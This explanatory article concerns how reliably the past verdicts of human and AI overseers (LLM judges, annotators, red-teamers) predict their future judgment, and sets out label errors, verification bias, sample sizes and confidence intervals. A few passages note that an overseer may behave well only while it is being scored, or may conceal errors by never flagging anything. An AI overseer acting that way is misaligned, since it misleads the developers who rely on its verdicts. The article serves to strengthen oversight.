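# How much track record is needed before trusting a human or AI overseer's judgment

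## What an overseer's track record is

AI developers rely on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to check what their systems produce. An *overseer* is a person or AI model whose verdicts somebody uses to accept, reject, score or probe the work of an AI system. An overseer's *track record* is the set of its past verdicts that somebody has checked against an answer taken as correct. Developers often choose overseers by their track records, expecting those who have judged well so far to keep judging well. Whether they are right to expect this depends on how long the record is, and also on several problems that a longer record would not fix.

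The question is most pressing in *scalable oversight*, the study of methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Nobody can easily check whether a given verdict was right in this setting, so the overseer's record on checkable cases may be the only evidence available. Laypeople have the same trouble with human specialists. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other. One natural answer is to ask which expert has been right more often.

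### A jury chosen on six debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) argue sixty policy debates against one another. Human experts would have cost too much, so Prasad and Nguyen used *LLM judges*, language models that grade or compare the outputs of AI systems, to decide who won each debate. They tested several candidate judges on six sample debates, checking how closely each agreed with human experts, whether it favoured one side, and how well it identified the points that decided a debate. They chose a jury of six, with two copies each of three models.

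Six cases can show only a little about a judge. Suppose a candidate sided with the experts in five of the six. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time in the long run would get that result in 35% of six-case trials, and one that agrees only 60% of the time would get it in 19%. Five out of six therefore favours the better judge by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence for handing over sixty verdicts.

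A lean to one side is even harder to detect from six debates. When the jury judged the full sixty, the Opposition won 43 of them, or 71.7%, although the researchers had worded the motions to be fair to both sides. An even-handed jury would still give the Opposition four or more of six balanced debates about a third of the time, so a lean of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in the trial. Only 23 of the sixty verdicts were unanimous, seven split three against three, and identical debates sometimes got different verdicts. The Opposition may also have won more often because it argued better, not because the jury favored it. We can't tell without expert verdicts on the sixty debates, and Prasad and Nguyen based their main findings on other evidence.

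### What goes into a record

The contents of a track record depend on the overseer's job. An *evaluator* is a person who reads an AI system's outputs and passes or fails them, or says which of two is better. A *judge model* is an LLM that does the same work. For both, the record is a list of verdicts, each right or wrong, or a list of stated probabilities, each scored against what turned out to be true. A *red-teamer* tries to make the system misbehave so that its developer learns of a flaw before someone else does, and the record is the number of flaws found per attempt.

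If a red team finds no flaw in fifty attempts, the system may be sound or the red team may be poor at finding flaws, and the count is the same in both cases. One way to tell is to test the red team on systems whose behaviour is already known. Anthropic did something close to this with Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural tests and running them against a target model, when it checked whether Bloom could reliably distinguish models with different behavioural tendencies.

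The most common score for plain verdicts is *accuracy*, the share that are right, but an overseer can have high accuracy and still miss bad outputs. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 outputs, ten of them bad, and flags eight of the bad ones and nine of the 90 good ones. Accuracy is 89%, since 8 + 81 verdicts are right. *Sensitivity*, the share of bad outputs an overseer flags, is 8 in 10, or 80%. *Specificity*, the share of good outputs it passes, is 81 in 90, or 90%. A colleague who passes all 100 outputs without reading them has a higher accuracy, 90%, but a sensitivity of zero.

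*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, gives a real example of this difference. The researchers compared two judge models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, on 504 answers that a team member had labelled by hand without seeing either model's verdicts. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%, so their accuracy was similar. But DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. This suggests that DeepSeek had higher sensitivity and Claude had higher specificity. The team chose DeepSeek, partly because they preferred understating their results to inflating them. A team more worried about understating its results could reasonably have chosen Claude.

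A track record contains more to score when the overseer states probabilities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. An overseer who puts 80% on an answer scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, overseers get their best expected score by stating their actual confidence. Someone who is 80% sure can expect 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.18 by saying 95%.

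People sometimes misunderstand this kind of quadratic score. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, showed human judges such a score during training, and many concluded that they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible. The researchers then stopped showing the score and had the judges play a calibration game instead. Before that change, the judges' probabilities partly measured how well each judge understood the scoring.

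### Skill, and the will to use it

An overseer's *performance* is the observed result, such as 22 right answers out of 24. *Skill* is the rate at which the overseer would be right over a very long run of similar cases. Performance also depends on luck and on how easy the particular questions were. Nobody can observe skill directly, so a record helps in judging future verdicts only to the extent that it lets someone estimate skill.

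An overseer needs more than skill. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, with help from AI advisers who could. In *debate*, a judge hears two advisers argue for opposed answers. In *consultancy*, the judge hears only one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment with both human and AI advisers, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They were concerned with experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately.

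In their consultancies, the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Even a consultant who understood the story perfectly would therefore argue for the right answer only half the time, and anyone who saw only that record would think the consultant was guessing. This example shows the difference between trusting someone's competence, which means believing they can tell good from bad, and trusting their motives, which means believing they will then say so. A track record measures both together, and only on the occasions when somebody was checking. A good record can come from an overseer who is able and honest, or from one who is able and has so far had reason to behave.

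### How overseers get chosen

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people for a week on easy questions with feedback, then had each person judge 24 harder questions without feedback, six in each of four versions of debate and consultancy. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low, which left 21 people. They deliberately did not select for accuracy, because they wanted a procedure that would still work on hard questions that nobody has the answers to.

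When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was very similar to the ranking by agreement. That is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because both rankings came from the same 24 answers per person. Human judges were also right in 88% of debates in the main experiment, so if the selection round was similar, the consensus was mostly correct. On a question where a misleading quotation fools most of the group, a judge who sees through it would score lower on agreement despite being right. *Metric Match* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to estimate the reliability of LLM judges, includes a warning not to conflate its estimate with accuracy.

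Commercial developers have also leaned on agreement. The paper on Meta's chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes four screening tests for the annotators who would write and rate answers:

- a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style;
- 42 questions on which a candidate had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time, plus two written examples;
- 31 questions of grading and ranking, where passing meant matching the team's preferences on more than 26;
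- a set of written responses, which Meta's staff graded by hand.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI screened the roughly forty labelers for its InstructGPT model largely by their agreement with the developers on sensitive content and preference rankings. This may be the right test when the developer's preferences are the standard, but it is a poor test of whether a labeler would catch a false claim that the developer's staff missed.

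Academic screening tests are often shorter. For *SimpleToM* (2024), a study of how models reason about other minds, workers qualified to annotate 3,600 stories by giving acceptable answers on five, and 19 of 100 passed. *QuALITY* (2021), the source of the reading questions in both debate experiments, used ten questions, including two made ambiguous to test whether workers would notice, and 45 of 148 passed. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) selected 29 annotators from 1,000 applicants. It required more than 85% agreement with in-house annotators on ten examples and rejected applicants whose reasons were incoherent.

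Judge models sometimes get longer trials. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) used 36 examples to choose the best of five judge configurations, which reached 90.3% agreement with manual labels on those examples. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled cases to tune the judge's instructions and held back another 108 for testing. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both sets, but the researchers picked Kimi because running Opus at full scale would have cost too much. Even the 504 cases in *Damage Predicts Recovery* provide less evidence for choosing between two judges than their number suggests. When the judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole 1.4-point gap between them comes from the 252 answers on which they differed. On those answers, the human sided with DeepSeek about three times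 in five.

Papers often leave out such details, so it is hard to say how typical these procedures are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers reported a recruitment strategy for 90.4% of the tasks and information on annotator training for 18.7%. Studies that used annotators to evaluate models documented them less fully than studies that used annotators to build datasets. Annotators may have been trained or tested even when a paper doesn't mention it, but readers then have no record to assess.

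### The argument from track record

The step from "this overseer has been right before" to "this overseer's next verdict deserves reliance" needs at least seven premises.

1. The labels are right. A *reference label* is the answer against which someone scores a verdict, and it may itself be wrong. In the time-series study the human annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.565, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A judge's 90.3% match with such labels is not quite the same thing as being right 90.3% of the time.

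2. There are enough cases. Five out of six fits a good judge and a mediocre one almost equally well.

3. The overseer was not picked by luck. If 1,000 people guessed at ten two-way choices, about eleven of them would get nine or more right, and a test that looked only at the score would hire all eleven.

4. The cases were comparable. An evaluator with 95% on easy outputs may be less skilled than one with 80% on hard ones.

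5. Skill lasts. People tire or change their standards, and a company can alter the model behind an unchanged name.

6. Skill carries over to the new cases. The 21 judges earned their places on questions about science-fiction stories, which leaves open how they would do with computer code or medical advice.

7. Conduct is the same when nobody is scoring. For *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), crowdworkers had to pass a seven-question test. In the open round that followed, most were careless and working as fast as they could for the pay. The researchers kept adding items with known answers, one for every four summaries, and went on monitoring even the workers they had approved.

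If all seven premises hold, the next verdict is about as likely to be right as the past ones were. Each premise can fail on its own. More cases fix a record that is too short. They also guard against picking an overseer who was just lucky, since practically none of 1,000 guessers would get 90 out of 100 two-way choices right. More cases alone do not help with the other five premises. If verdicts are scored against bad labels, or collected while the overseer knew that someone was watching, a thousand more of them make the measured accuracy more precise but no closer to the accuracy that matters. An overseer may still be good when a premise fails, but the record does not settle the question, and trust would need some other support. The following sections take the premises in this order, then discuss how much evidence a given use requires.

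## Which verdicts count as correct

An overseer's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the reference labels. The usefulness of that figure depends on the source of the labels, which is usually a proof, a later event, an expert or a panel.

### Four kinds of reference label

The safest label is an answer that somebody can prove. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to look for bugs in it, and ran tests to determine whether the code was correct. An overseer's score against labels like these is very close to its true accuracy. The two can still differ because code can pass every test and have a bug that the tests don't cover.

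Later events supply the labels for forecasts. Few people dispute these labels, but they arrive slowly. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that half the questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, stayed open for 81 days or more. A single outcome also shows little about whether a probability was sound. If a forecaster gave an event a 70% chance and it didn't happen, the cause could be poor judgment or bad luck, so measuring how well the forecaster's probabilities match reality requires averaging over many events.

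When the label is an expert's opinion, the score measures agreement with that expert, and experts miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes written by AI, cites a vendor's finding that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor had an interest in that result, and some of the extra errors may be false alarms. But if clinicians do miss that many errors, scoring a reviewer against their labels will count many correct catches as false alarms.

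Experts can also misunderstand the task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that one judge model agreed with a human annotator on seven cases out of ten, and attributes the disagreements mainly to the human misreading the rubric. That explanation may well be right, but if researchers blame the human for every disagreement, the judge's record can never count against it.

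Using a panel's majority or average verdict reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but the overseer's score then depends on who is on the panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge model with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, but they seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated. A report that this judge "correlates with human ratings at 0.5" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also says who the raters were.

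Pooled labels can also make a judge model look better than it should in comparisons with people. Researchers often compare how well a judge agrees with the pooled human rating to how well the human raters agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that this gives the judge an easier target, because pooling removes much of the noise in individual ratings. A fairer test holds out each human in turn and compares that person's ratings with the pooled ratings of the rest.

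### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. The overseer is right with probability a, the label is right with probability g, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right, which has probability ag. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability (1 − a)(1 − g). So

measured agreement = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g).

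An overseer with 95% accuracy, judged against labels with 90% accuracy, would score 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect overseer would score only 0.90. Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between overseers. An overseer with 85% accuracy would score 0.78, so a true gap of ten points would be measured as eight.

Anyone who knows g can calculate accuracy from measured agreement as (measured agreement − (1 − g)) / (2g − 1), which here is 0.76 / 0.80, or 0.95. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a correction of this kind for scores based on an AI judge's labels. Humans checked 3,212 of those labels and agreed with 97.5% of them, so a score of 90% against the AI's labels would correspond to about 88% against human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) has a more general version in which human labelers can make the two kinds of error at different rates.

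All of these corrections assume some form of independence. There is good reason to doubt that assumption, because the same cases tend to be hard for everybody, and a misleading answer that fooled the labeler may well fool the overseer too. Each wrong label lowers the overseer's measured accuracy if the overseer was right and raises it if the overseer made the same mistake. Measured accuracy therefore exceeds true accuracy whenever the overseer shares more than half of the labels' errors.

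If ten of 100 cases have wrong labels, an overseer who judges every case correctly agrees with only 90 labels and scores 90. Suppose a second overseer gets 15 cases wrong, and eight of those mistakes match the wrong labels. That overseer agrees with 83 of the 90 correct labels and eight of the ten wrong ones, and so scores 91, higher than the perfect overseer despite a true accuracy of 85%.

These errors carry over into the scores the overseer gives other systems. Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to recover the 50% from the judge's error rates, but developers have to estimate those rates from labeled cases. If the labels share the judge's mistakes, the correction will be too small.

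### The examiner in the minority

Sometimes experts disagree because the standard is unclear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules, the official answer and the candidate's essay.

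In three of the 15 essays, the candidate reached the right conclusion but never cited section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which the official answer treats as decisive. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 points out of 10 for a right answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for a right answer with good reasoning, but they don't make clear which applies when the answer omits that section. Examiner A gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

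Nearly all the models graded the disputed essays more like B and C than like A. Twenty-two of the 26 averaged 5 or more on these essays, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, but it gave one of the three essays a 5.5. Ability didn't seem to matter much. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and both the best and the worst of them graded more like B and C.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that developers build in this lean when they choose a judge model the usual way, by picking the one that agrees best with the panel. Two of the three panelists read the rules one way, so a judge who read them as A does would agree less with the panel and be rejected. The researchers had no such judge to test, but the examiners' scores support their argument. The panel's average for the three essays is about 5.1. B's average is 1.6 points from that, C's is 2.1 and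 A's is 3.7. A judge who gave all three essays a 5 would look better than any of the examiners, although no examiner gave any of them a 5.

A could be right if section 1023/1 is decisive, because a candidate who never mentions it has reached the right conclusion without the provision that supports it. But under A's reading, a right answer with an incomplete argument scores below a wrong answer with a good argument, which can earn 2 to 4 points. That looks strange, but the grading rules allow it, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both readings as legitimate. A was also a little stricter on the other twelve essays, averaging 5.5 against 6.3 and 6.1, but this explains only a small part of a gap of more than five points.

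A two-to-one vote can't settle what the rules mean, though the Bar Council could by rewriting them. Three essays on one question are too few to show how often such splits occur. But the minority reading may be the more useful one for choosing an overseer. A developer worried about AI systems that reach acceptable conclusions by bad reasoning would want a judge like A, and selecting for agreement with the panel would rule that judge out. Reporting a judge's agreement with each examiner separately would at least show when this happens.

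### Errors that nobody looks for

Even perfectly accurate labels can mislead if they cover the wrong cases. If reviewers check only the outputs that an overseer flags, they will find its false alarms but not the errors it missed. This is *verification bias*. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes it in medicine, where algorithms search health records for patients with some condition. Clinicians often read the charts of all the patients an algorithm has picked out, and few or none of the others.

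Checking only the cases an overseer flags can leave many of its errors undetected. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited labels that Qwen, a language model, had given to LinkedIn records, and found eight false positives and 62 misses among 350 records. Checking only the records Qwen flagged would have revealed the eight false positives but none of the misses.

Using several overseers narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of selecting relevant studies for a literature review. Reviewers had verified 316 records as eligible. A later run of GPT-5.4 then kept 13 records that none of the four original workflows had put forward. Nobody has established whether those 13 were eligible, but if any were, all four workflows missed them and none of their scores reflected it.

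The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases too. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol for this in AI training. A cheap overseer reads every answer and flags those it believes are wrong. All flagged answers go to a more expensive judge, and so does each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The random selection happens after the overseer has decided and stays hidden from it, so an overseer can't conceal errors by never flagging anything. An answer the judge hasn't seen must not be recorded as correct.

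The reviewed answers are then a lopsided sample, because they include every flagged answer but only some of the rest. To correct for this, each reviewed answer counts as one divided by its chance of review. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, the overseer flags 100 of them, and unflagged answers have a 10% chance of review:

| | Answers | Reviewed | Found wrong | Found right | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
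| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 90 | 4 | 86 | 10 |

The four misses stand for about 40, so the overseer caught 80 of roughly 120 wrong answers, a sensitivity of about 67%. A review of only the flagged answers would have found no misses. Someone who reviewed both groups but ignored the weights would overestimate sensitivity at 80 out of 84 (95%) and underestimate specificity at 86 out of 106 (81%), when the corrected specificity is 860 out of 880 (98%). In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that this kind of weighting gave much less biased estimates than treating the reviewed cases as the whole group.

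The corrected figure is still rough because it depends heavily on four answers. Four errors in 90 reviews are compatible with anything from about 10 to 100 misses among the 900, which puts sensitivity somewhere between 44% and 89%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of AI scanners that look for rule violations. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark, but they struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their estimates of sensitivity had wide margins. Random review also doesn't correct the judge's own mistakes. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the weighted figure is an unbiased estimate of what the judge would conclude about all the answers, which may differ from the truth.

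### Scoring without answers

When an overseer has to be chosen before any labels exist, one option is a *proxy score*, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the crowd's consensus. It works like a Brier score with the consensus in place of the outcome. Khan and colleagues used a similar idea to screen their debate judges, rewarding agreement with the group.

The argument for proxy scores is good when the crowd is right on average. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 70% chance, and such events happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives it probability p has an expected Brier score of (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The first term is the proxy score. The second is the same for everyone who answers the question, so proxy scores and expected Brier scores rank forecasters in the same order.

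Atanasov and Himmelstein tested this on 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, splitting each person's questions into two random halves. Proxy scores on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other. Accuracy on one half was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74, but measuring it required waiting for the outcomes. Proxy scores based only on people's first forecasts, which are available almost at once, had a correlation of 0.52. Atanasov and Himmelstein also report an earlier result by Witkowski and colleagues, who compared forecasters in pairs. The forecaster with the better proxy score over 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

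These results are impressive for a method that uses no answers, but the crowd was good. Its members regularly saw their real Brier scores, so they could learn from their mistakes. A crowd that never finds out whether it was right may be much less reliable.

When the crowd is wrong, proxy scores penalize forecasters who correctly disagree with it. Suppose the consensus on some event is 30%, one forecaster says 30%, another says 80%, and the event happens. The first has a perfect proxy score of 0 and the second has 0.25, but their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.04. This averages out if the crowd's errors are scattered across questions, but if the crowd makes a systematic error, the proxy score will keep favoring forecasters who make the same one.

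Researchers have tried to relax the assumption of an unbiased crowd. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) treats the available answers as noisy labels and adjusts for their estimated error, much like the label formula above. In a test on more than 1,000 forecasters, its scores closely tracked the forecasters' true Brier scores. Another method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and favors answers that are more common than people predicted. This can help an informed minority who know that most people will get a question wrong.

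Panels of AI judges may be especially prone to shared blind spots. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, the results can become consistent with each other while drifting from human judgment, for example by favoring fluency over accuracy. They conclude that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate a model judge. In the Thai study, a proxy score based on the 26 models would have ranked Examiner A last of the three on the disputed essays, whichever reading of the rules was correct.

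## How many checked verdicts measure accuracy

Even when every label is right, the accuracy in a short record can differ a lot from an overseer's true accuracy by chance. The usual way to estimate this difference is the *binomial model*, which treats each verdict as an independent draw with the same probability p of being right. Over n cases, the observed accuracy typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), called the *standard error*. For an overseer with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error over 100 cases is 3 percentage points. About 95% of such records show an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or between 84% and 96%.

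### The margin of error on one record

A *95% confidence interval* reverses this calculation by using the observed accuracy to give a range for skill. The method's ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The textbook method takes the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed accuracy standing in for p. If an overseer gets 22 of 24 cases right, the range is 81% to 103%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the overseer gets 20 of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the range is 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct verdicts can't prove perfect skill. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults when they applied the formula to a real 20-question test of how AI models use tools.

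The formula fails because a score near 100% makes the standard error look too small. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by testing each possible skill level with its own standard error. An overseer with 74% skill has a standard error of 8.9 points over 24 cases. A score of 22 out of 24 is 1.96 standard errors above 74%, so 74% is barely plausible. The Wilson range is 74% to 98%, and for 20 out of 20 it is 84% to 100%. The *exact* or Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly and gives 73% to 99% for 22 out of 24. It contains the true skill level at least as often as stated, but it is often a little wider than necessary.

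Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the textbook method for AI evaluations with many questions, and nobody seems to dispute it for thousands of cases. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The shortfall is larger for accurate overseers with short records. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with high accuracy and fewer than 50 cases, the intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes as little as 60%.

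Planning a test is simpler. For a margin of d either side, the textbook formula requires about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/d² cases:

| True accuracy | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 1,540 | 6,150 |
| 90% | 140 | 865 | 3,460 |
| 95% | 73 | 460 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The smallest entries are somewhat too low. Anglin also gives figures for the Agresti-Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's but adds two right and two wrong verdicts to the record before calculating. It requires 145 cases instead of 140 at 90% accuracy, and 93 instead of 73 at 95%. All these figures assume that the tester fixes the number of cases in advance and doesn't stop early when the results look good.

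### Comparing two overseers

A developer choosing between two overseers needs to know which is better, and this usually takes more cases than measuring either one. The standard calculation assumes a 5% two-sided test, which reports a difference only when a gap that large, in either direction, would arise less than 5% of the time between equally skilled overseers. It also sets the test's *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually at 80%. If the overseers judge separate cases, each needs about

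n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing an overseer with 80% accuracy from one with 90% takes about 200 cases per overseer. For 90% and 92%, it takes about 3,200, because the gap is five times smaller and the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap. Even with that many cases, one comparison in five would miss the difference.

Giving both overseers the same cases reduces the number of labels needed in two ways. One set of 200 labels serves both, whereas separate sets would require 400. The overseers also tend to find the same cases hard, so much of the luck in drawing easy or hard cases cancels out when they are compared. If r is the correlation between their successes, the sum in square brackets falls by 2r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). When r is 0.5, distinguishing 80% from 90% accuracy takes about 100 shared cases, and distinguishing 90% from 92% takes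 about 1,600.

*McNemar's test* compares two overseers on shared cases, using only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose that on 100 shared cases both overseers are right on 78 and both wrong on 8, while overseer A alone is right on 2 and overseer B alone on 12. Equally skilled overseers would tend to split those 14 cases about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. If A had instead scored 80 and B 90 on separate sets of 100 cases, the evidence of a difference would be borderline, because equally skilled overseers would show a gap at least that large about 5% of the time.

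Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 pairs of AI models on a public leaderboard. Accounting for the fact that both models in a pair had answered the same questions reduced the number of questions needed to compare them by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 displayed gaps were too small to detect with 80% power on that leaderboard. These models were taking tests, but the same arithmetic applies to overseers.

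*Judging the Judges* (2026) used this kind of test to compare ways of reducing bias in AI judges on the same 400 cases. If two versions of a judge differed in correctness on 45 of those cases, one would have to be right on at least 30 of the 45 for the difference to be statistically significant, a gap of almost four percentage points in accuracy. As the paper notes, a non-significant result does not prove that a strategy has no effect.

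### When bad outputs are rare

If 5% of outputs are bad, an overseer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy mostly measures specificity, the share of good outputs approved. Only 50 of 1,000 verdicts then test sensitivity, the share of bad outputs caught. If the overseer catches 45 of those 50, the Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 79% to 96%, while specificity has a margin of about two points. Anglin stresses that the sample size that matters for sensitivity is the number of truly bad cases. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points takes about 140 bad outputs, which at a rate of 5% means labeling about 2,800 outputs.

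It takes less work to build the test from outputs already known to be good or bad. With 140 of each, a developer can measure sensitivity and specificity to within about five points, then calculate how the overseer would do at any rate of bad outputs. If an overseer scores 90% on both and 5% of outputs are bad, it will raise 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms per 1,000 outputs, so only about a third of its flags will be right. In a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, nine in ten would be right. This approach works only if the known bad outputs are about as hard to spot as the ones the overseer will meet in use.

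### Counting a red-teamer's finds

Suppose one red-teamer finds ten flaws and another finds five in the same number of hours. If they are equally skilled, who finds each flaw is like the toss of a fair coin, and 15 tosses split 10 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The first red-teamer's true rate of finding flaws could be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.5 times the second's.

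Doubling the hours might give 20 finds against 10, but a gap that large would still happen about 10% of the time if the two were equally skilled. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in skill, a developer needs about 70 finds in total.

This calculation assumes that finds are independent, but they often aren't. A red-teamer who discovers one working trick can quickly turn it into ten variants, and counting all ten would make the record look far more informative than it is. Counting only distinct flaws helps, though someone then has to decide which flaws are distinct.

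### Cases that come in groups

Verdicts in a record are often related too. An evaluator may judge ten answers to the same prompt, or ten outputs from the same model, and someone who misunderstands the prompt may get most of the ten wrong. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all turn out the same way. With m cases per group, the variance of the observed accuracy grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

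design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

If 200 verdicts fall into 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 verdicts are about as informative as 71 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from about four percentage points to seven. Anglin's simulations support a further correction when there are few groups, which would reduce the 71 to about 63.

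A correlation of 0.2 is fairly high by the standards of other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values fall between 0 and 0.2, with a wide range. But grouping can have a larger effect in AI evaluation than in this example. Miller found that accounting for it roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, so each question provided only about a ninth as much information as an independent one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

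Adding more verdicts from the same groups helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.2 within groups, a group is never worth more than five independent cases, so 20 groups are worth at most 100, however many verdicts each contains. Doubling the number of groups would help more than adding verdicts to the existing ones.

Asking an AI judge about the same case many times has a similar limit. Repetition averages out randomness in the judge's answers, but not the luck of which cases the tester chose. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition reduces it by more than two thirds.

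Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the record contains only a quarter of the evidence it seems to. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the ranking were too small to detect reliably, and six were too small after accounting for the clustering of questions by subject.

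### Stretching true labels with AI labels

Scoring an overseer against expert labels is expensive, and labels from an AI model are cheaper but can be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses a small number of expert labels to correct for errors in a large number of AI labels.

Suppose an overseer has given 2,100 yes-or-no verdicts, an AI model has labeled every case, and an expert has labeled 100 cases chosen at random. The 100 cases with both labels come out like this:

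| | Verdict matches AI label | Verdict differs from AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right by expert label | 80 | 10 |
| Verdict wrong by expert label | 2 | 8 |

The method has three steps:

1. Score the other 2,000 verdicts against the AI labels. Suppose 84% match.
2. On the 100 cases with both labels, find the AI labels' error. The overseer scores 90% by the expert's labels and 82% by the AI's, so the AI labels understate accuracy by eight points.
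3. Add the eight points to the 84%, for an estimate of 92%.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the AI labels are, as long as the expert's cases are a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size and notes that PPI doesn't need separate estimates of the AI's sensitivity and specificity.

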